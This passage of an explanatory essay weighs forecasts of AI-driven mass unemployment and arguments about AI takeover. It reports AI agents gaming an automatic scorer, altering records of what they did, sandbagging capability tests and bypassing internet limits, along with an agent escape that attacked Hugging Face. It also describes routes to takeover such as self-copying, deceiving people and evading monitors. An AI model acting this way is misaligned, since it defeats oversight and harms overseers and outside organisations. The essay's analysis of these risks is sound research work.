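Amodei predicts that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent, two claims that people often treat as one. In the Stanford data, workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups make up less than 6 per cent of employment. If half of them lost their jobs and found no other work, unemployment would rise by at most about 3 percentage points, to roughly 7 per cent. The total could be higher because entry-level workers can be older than 25 and each new class of graduates would add to it, but reaching 10 per cent would probably require AI to replace many experienced workers too. Amodei expects this, and wrote in January 2026 that AI would move from the less skilled to the more skilled. He also warned of a class of people who would be unemployed or earn very low wages, so his scenario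 could partly come true without high unemployment.

Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, attributes the lack of any significant effect so far to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in the government's catalogue includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and people with more expertise get better results from it and recover more easily from its mistakes. This is evidence against the first two premises as of mid-2026.

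Acemoglu's worst case is as bleak as the lower end of Amodei's range. He told the television programme *60 Minutes* that American unemployment could triple over the next decade, to about 12 per cent, if businesses and politicians do nothing to change course. He worries mainly about speed, because the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years and AI is changing many sectors within one or two years. He also expects AI to add little to output, which is compatible with high unemployment if firms use AI to replace people without becoming much more productive, as with the so-so technologies he has described. He thinks better-designed AI and different taxes could prevent this outcome.

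Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, and the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner published four scenarios in spring 2026 for how AI could affect output and employment. In the mildest, AI raises output moderately and hardly reduces employment. In the most extreme, output grows much faster and unemployment stays high. The three did not estimate how likely each scenario is. The Harvard Gazette describes a case in which AI keeps 3 million people, or roughly 2 per cent of the labour force, out of work at any time. If these people were added to today's unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 6 per cent.

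Even that would be a serious problem. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007. National unemployment never passed 6.5 per cent in those years, but many factory towns did not recover. Elmendorf, Dynan and Sheiner suggest preparing with measures such as retraining, shorter working weeks and wage insurance, which would replace part of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job.

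Berger also expects AI to change many jobs and reduce some people's pay while unemployment stays fairly normal. He thinks recessions will remain the main cause of high unemployment. He notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than almost anyone's.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that large-scale job displacement is one of the risks, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Many leading economists evidently take the possibility seriously, but we can't tell how many expect mass unemployment, because the statement gives no probability and mentions major gains in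 living standards as another possible result.

### How much do today's data say about 2030?

Elmendorf thinks events so far have "very little predictive power" for the labour market in five, ten or fifteen years. He thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next two decades, but expects most of the people affected to find new work.

The flow formula supports his caution. When the rates of job loss and job finding change permanently, unemployment closes a share *s* + *f* of the remaining gap to its new level each month, using the new rates. If the new level is 10 per cent, that share is about 32 per cent if only job losses rise, and 12.5 per cent if only job finding falls. Even at the slower pace, unemployment would close about 80 per cent of the gap within a year, so it would give little warning. If AI agents became reliable enough in early 2029 to replace large numbers of office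 workers, unemployment could still be 4 per cent at the end of 2028 and approach 10 per cent within a year. Low unemployment in 2026 therefore shows little more than that this has not started.

Today's data are more informative about how quickly firms act on what AI can do. AI could already help with a large share of office tasks in 2024 and 2025, yet firms did not begin mass layoffs. Amodei's assumption that companies would soon move from using AI to assist workers to using it to replace them is therefore less likely to be right. But this evidence could become outdated if future systems need less supervision, because firms have kept people partly to check AI's work. The evidence supports McCrory's forecast that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment within a year, but it is too weak to rule out Amodei's forecast for 2030.

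Even if the current trend continued, it would not amount to mass unemployment by 2030. In the Stanford data, the employment gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI grew by 4 percentage points in 11 months for workers aged 22 to 25. At that pace, it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030, equal to only around 2 per cent of total employment. For AI to cause mass unemployment, the effect would have to spread to experienced workers. There is only a hint of that among people aged 26 to 30, whose gap is 5 points in one Stanford sample and 7 in the other, with only the larger figure statistically significant.

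## Could AI or robots take control from people?

Even mass unemployment would leave governments in charge and able to respond, but the takeover prediction is that people could lose that power too. Researchers worry about three ways this could happen, all less dramatic than the robot army attacks usually shown in films. AI systems might seize control suddenly, against everyone's wishes. People might hand over one decision after another until they have little influence left. Or a small group might use AI to take power from everyone else.

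### Why a takeover would not need robots

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument that AI could suddenly take over. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists ways an AI system could gain power, most of which need only an internet connection. The system could break into computers, steal or earn money, and run more copies of itself on rented machines. It could pay, deceive or blackmail people into doing physical work. Many employees never meet the owners of their company, so they might not notice that their instructions came from a machine.

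There are obstacles to all of this. Banks, governments and technology companies watch for intruders, and their defences will improve as AI does. Weapons research or manufacturing takes laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide.

Robots would matter more after a takeover, because the AI would depend on power stations and chip factories that need repairs, and humanoid robots are still far too scarce to do that work. An AI system in control would therefore need human workers for a long time, which makes early human extinction less likely than takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to invent much faster ways of building things. This prediction assumes it could avoid most of the slow experiments that hold back human researchers.

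### The argument in four premises

The argument for sudden takeover needs four things to be true:

1. AI systems become able to gain power and keep it.
2. Some of them pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. Safeguards fail to stop them.
4. People cannot reverse the failure.

An "aim" here is a result that a system's behaviour tends towards, whether or not the system feels anything. Developers shape a modern AI model's aims by rewarding some outputs during training, not by writing the aims in line by line, and the model may learn something slightly different from what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

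That mistake was harmless, but Carlsmith argues that a more capable system with the wrong aim could be dangerous. More money and computing power make almost any long-term aim easier to achieve, and a system can't pursue its aim once it is switched off. A system could therefore seek power without hating people.

Carlsmith divides his own version into six premises. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

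| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than attractive-looking ones that would | 40% | 21% |
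| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 to more than 10 per cent. He tells readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also warns that most people he talks to about the subject are worried about it, which may have influenced him.

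Yudkowsky and Soares, who are almost certain of disaster, compare training AI to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out calories but produced people who enjoy diet drinks containing almost none. They expect training to likewise produce AI with aims that nobody chose. They also think humanity gets only one real attempt at making powerful AI safe, because developers can test a safety method on systems too weak to take over, but if it then fails on a stronger one, nobody will be able to try again.

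The two positions lead to very different estimates of the risk. If Carlsmith's first two premises are true, his probabilities for the remaining four give a risk of about 10 per cent. The risk would be 81 per cent if each of those four were 95 per cent likely.

The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks because nobody steered evolution, while developers choose how to train AI and can examine the result. The claim that people have only one chance to get it right depends on how suddenly AI improves. If progress is gradual, weaker systems should fail first, in ways that people can study and correct. If AI speeds up its own development, people may have little time to do this.

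### Why linked premises raise the total

Multiplying probabilities can give a number that is much too low. Suppose a forecaster gives the first of the four premises a probability of 60 per cent and each of the other three 50 per cent. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%

But suppose the last three all depend on how hard it is to control what AI learns to aim for. The forecaster thinks it equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the three premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each premise is still 50 per cent likely on its own, but the chance of all four is now

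0.6 × (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 15.6%

The answer doubles because the premises tend to be true or false together. If some AI systems develop unintended aims, the problem is probably hard, so the safeguards are more likely to fail too. The forecaster should therefore judge each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Of the last three probabilities, which all started at 50 per cent, the first stays the same, the second rises to 68 per cent and the third to 76 per cent.

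Carlsmith's method allows for connections between the premises, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises hold. He admits that people may struggle to imagine those earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. A long list of premises can also lower the overall probability, since people are reluctant to call any single step almost certain. And a takeover could happen in some way that doesn't fit the list.

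Premises can also be linked in the opposite direction. If a frightening failure leads governments to impose much stricter controls, a later failure becomes less likely, and simply multiplying the separate probabilities gives too high a number. Carlsmith expects some warnings of this kind, which is one reason his probability for large-scale damage is 65 per cent and not higher.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

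Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades and under human control, as electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but deny that a capable system must become powerful, because people decide which accounts, machines and weapons it can use. They also expect people with AI tools to keep up with AI in most fields. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction already looks doubtful after an AI won the Metaculus Cup, although they were thinking especially of teams of people with simple software.

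In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could show whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. In their view, a company would notice a system with dangerous aims long before trusting it with anything important. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because somebody had told it to get them quickly, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned.

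Trying a system on small tasks first works only if its behaviour there predicts what it will do in important ones. One condition for a takeover, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that some systems can distinguish training from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise tests. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem and point out that AI can help detect it.

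*AI as Normal Technology* recommends combining several safeguards. A company can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it, make its actions reversible and shut it down automatically if it crosses a limit. Banks, power companies and other possible targets can improve their own defences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such controls are enough when the AI itself has the wrong aims. A superintelligence might find a way around several safeguards at once, especially if they share a weakness.

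Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the danger of irreversible failure is resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are often poorly defended, and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise around AI. An AI system that escaped wouldn't have to wait either, so the slow adoption that protects jobs offers much less protection against these threats. Their original essay also excludes military AI, where a loss of control might be hardest to reverse.

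Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to reject near-certain doom, but they are less convincing on how well people could contain a system that can recognise a test and hide what it is doing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues for dealing with more urgent harms first. Since then, extreme risks and urgent harms have become harder to separate, because AI agents have attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

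### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could solve computer security problems. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise until a week later that its own agents were responsible.

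METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, studied the attack at OpenAI's request. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but risked failing if the automatic scorer detected this. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents also altered records of what they had done.

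The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue an aim nobody intended, work together on it and get past safeguards. It also shows how a narrow aim can lead a system to seek access it was never given. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and no one has found evidence that they sought lasting power. They were also running with fewer safeguards than usual, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main attack lasted a few days and fell far short of a takeover that a major state could not reverse.

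The investigators relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. They also examined only events between 7 and 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should find out after such an incident, including whether particular training encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Those answers would be more useful for judging the risk of takeover than the number of agents involved.

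Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had configured the tests wrongly. This shows that the problem extended beyond OpenAI and that ordinary human mistakes can let a capable system act outside its test environment. The breaches are weaker evidence of unintended aims, because a model told to practise hacking may mistake a real target for part of the exercise.

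An AI system trying to survive a shutdown would probably have to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on simplified versions of the steps this would take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that the best models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. AI is therefore gaining an ability that a takeover would probably require, and newer models are likely to do better still.

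But, as with a robot's household chores, the chance of failure grows with each step. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, only 13 per cent of escape attempts would work. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that models still could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. AISI's tests also measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show that it would try on its own.

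OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision suggests that developers still can't dependably control their most capable models. It also shows a safeguard working, since OpenAI found the problem and gave up a valuable product launch. How dangerous the model was, and whether another company would have done the same, remain unclear.

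### The pauses that followed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped having outsiders test its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

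These pauses support Carlsmith's view that people may correct early failures before something worse happens. But on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company noticed this failure much sooner than the one in July, but its new precautions had not prevented it.

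These pauses were voluntary, and they help only if developers use the time to find the cause. If they only block the route one agent used, a more capable agent may find another.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions that they no longer oversee them meaningfully, even if no AI system breaks a rule. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control.

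Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why a loss of human control might be hard to reverse. Governments have had to give some weight to their people's interests because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In OECD countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of all tax revenue. If AI did most of the work, a government could collect its revenue from a few companies and would lose less by ignoring everyone else.

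Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Oil revenue let Equatorial Guinea's rulers neglect most of the population, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has used the money largely for the public. Strong institutions may therefore protect people even when the state no longer needs their labour, but it is unclear whether they would if AI also replaced most officials, journalists and soldiers.

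Competition could also push companies to hand decisions to AI. A bank that approves loans in seconds will attract customers from one whose staff read every application. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a person has to approve every AI decision, the person often approves them without proper checks, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They still expect firms to keep control through audits and monitoring, because unreliable AI loses money. They consider the erosion of democracy and growing inequality more important risks than a sudden takeover, but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

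Their commercial argument explains well why a bank would fix an AI that approves bad loans. Market pressure offers less protection when AI makes money for a company but harms people who are not its customers. They themselves cite social media as a business where market pressure failed to prevent such harm.

Gradual loss of influence to AI is difficult to measure, and nobody has shown that it is happening on a large scale. Heavy use of AI doesn't show that people have lost influence, because a doctor can consult AI about every patient and still overrule it. Better measures would be how often people notice and correct AI's mistakes, and whether a hospital or ministry could keep working for a week with its AI switched off.

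### A small group taking power

Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the protection people have when soldiers and officials can refuse orders, because AI systems doing the same jobs might obey whoever controls them. A developer could secretly make a system loyal to one person before selling it to the government. A head of state or company leader could also keep the most capable AI for their own use, giving a small group the planning and hacking abilities of a large organisation.

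Making AI follow its operator's intentions would not solve this problem, since a coup leader would want an obedient system. Robots also matter more in a coup than in a takeover by AI itself. Holding a city against its inhabitants usually takes armed force, and most police officers and soldiers are still people who can refuse orders. Military drones have reduced the number of people needed for some kinds of attack, but they can't yet run a checkpoint or arrest a crowd.

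The argument that people could use AI to stage a coup rests on reasoning rather than incidents, because no coup has yet succeeded by using AI to replace the people who would have refused to take part. But it requires fewer new assumptions than the argument that AI itself could take over, because people have often tried to seize power. Governments can also use some familiar safeguards, such as requiring several people to approve the most dangerous uses of AI, keeping records that outsiders can inspect, and insisting that military systems refuse unlawful orders.

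Protecting against one kind of takeover can increase the risk of another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that limiting advanced AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. Making AI widely available would weaken any would-be dictator's advantage but create more places from which a dangerous system could escape.

### Why estimates of extinction risk differ

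Surveys of extinction risk do not all cover the same outcome. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a takeover that everyone survived could count. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people alive, and about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

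| Group and year | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no date given | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
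| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |

The researchers' answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate was 10 per cent for the narrower question and 5 per cent for the broader one. Different researchers answered each question, and mentioning loss of control may have made a disaster easier to imagine. A difference between 5 and 10 per cent in such surveys therefore means little.

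Researchers' answers also varied widely around the median. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey's finding that 38 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as human extinction. Yet about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only around 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

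In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. They spent months exchanging arguments and could win money for persuading others, but their views hardly moved closer. Some experts may have entered the field because they already feared AI. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and AI has never caused an extinction. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, the superforecasters by more. They gave their answers before ChatGPT came out, so the figures are a poor guide to what they would say now.

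The Forecasting Research Institute looked further into the gap in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. At the end, the worried group gave a median 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave about 0.1 per cent.

The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. The most useful question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. AISI's results are a partial step towards that finding. But learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, because the two sides mostly disagreed about the longer term and about how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. Their estimates for the next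 thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other very bad outcome at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent.
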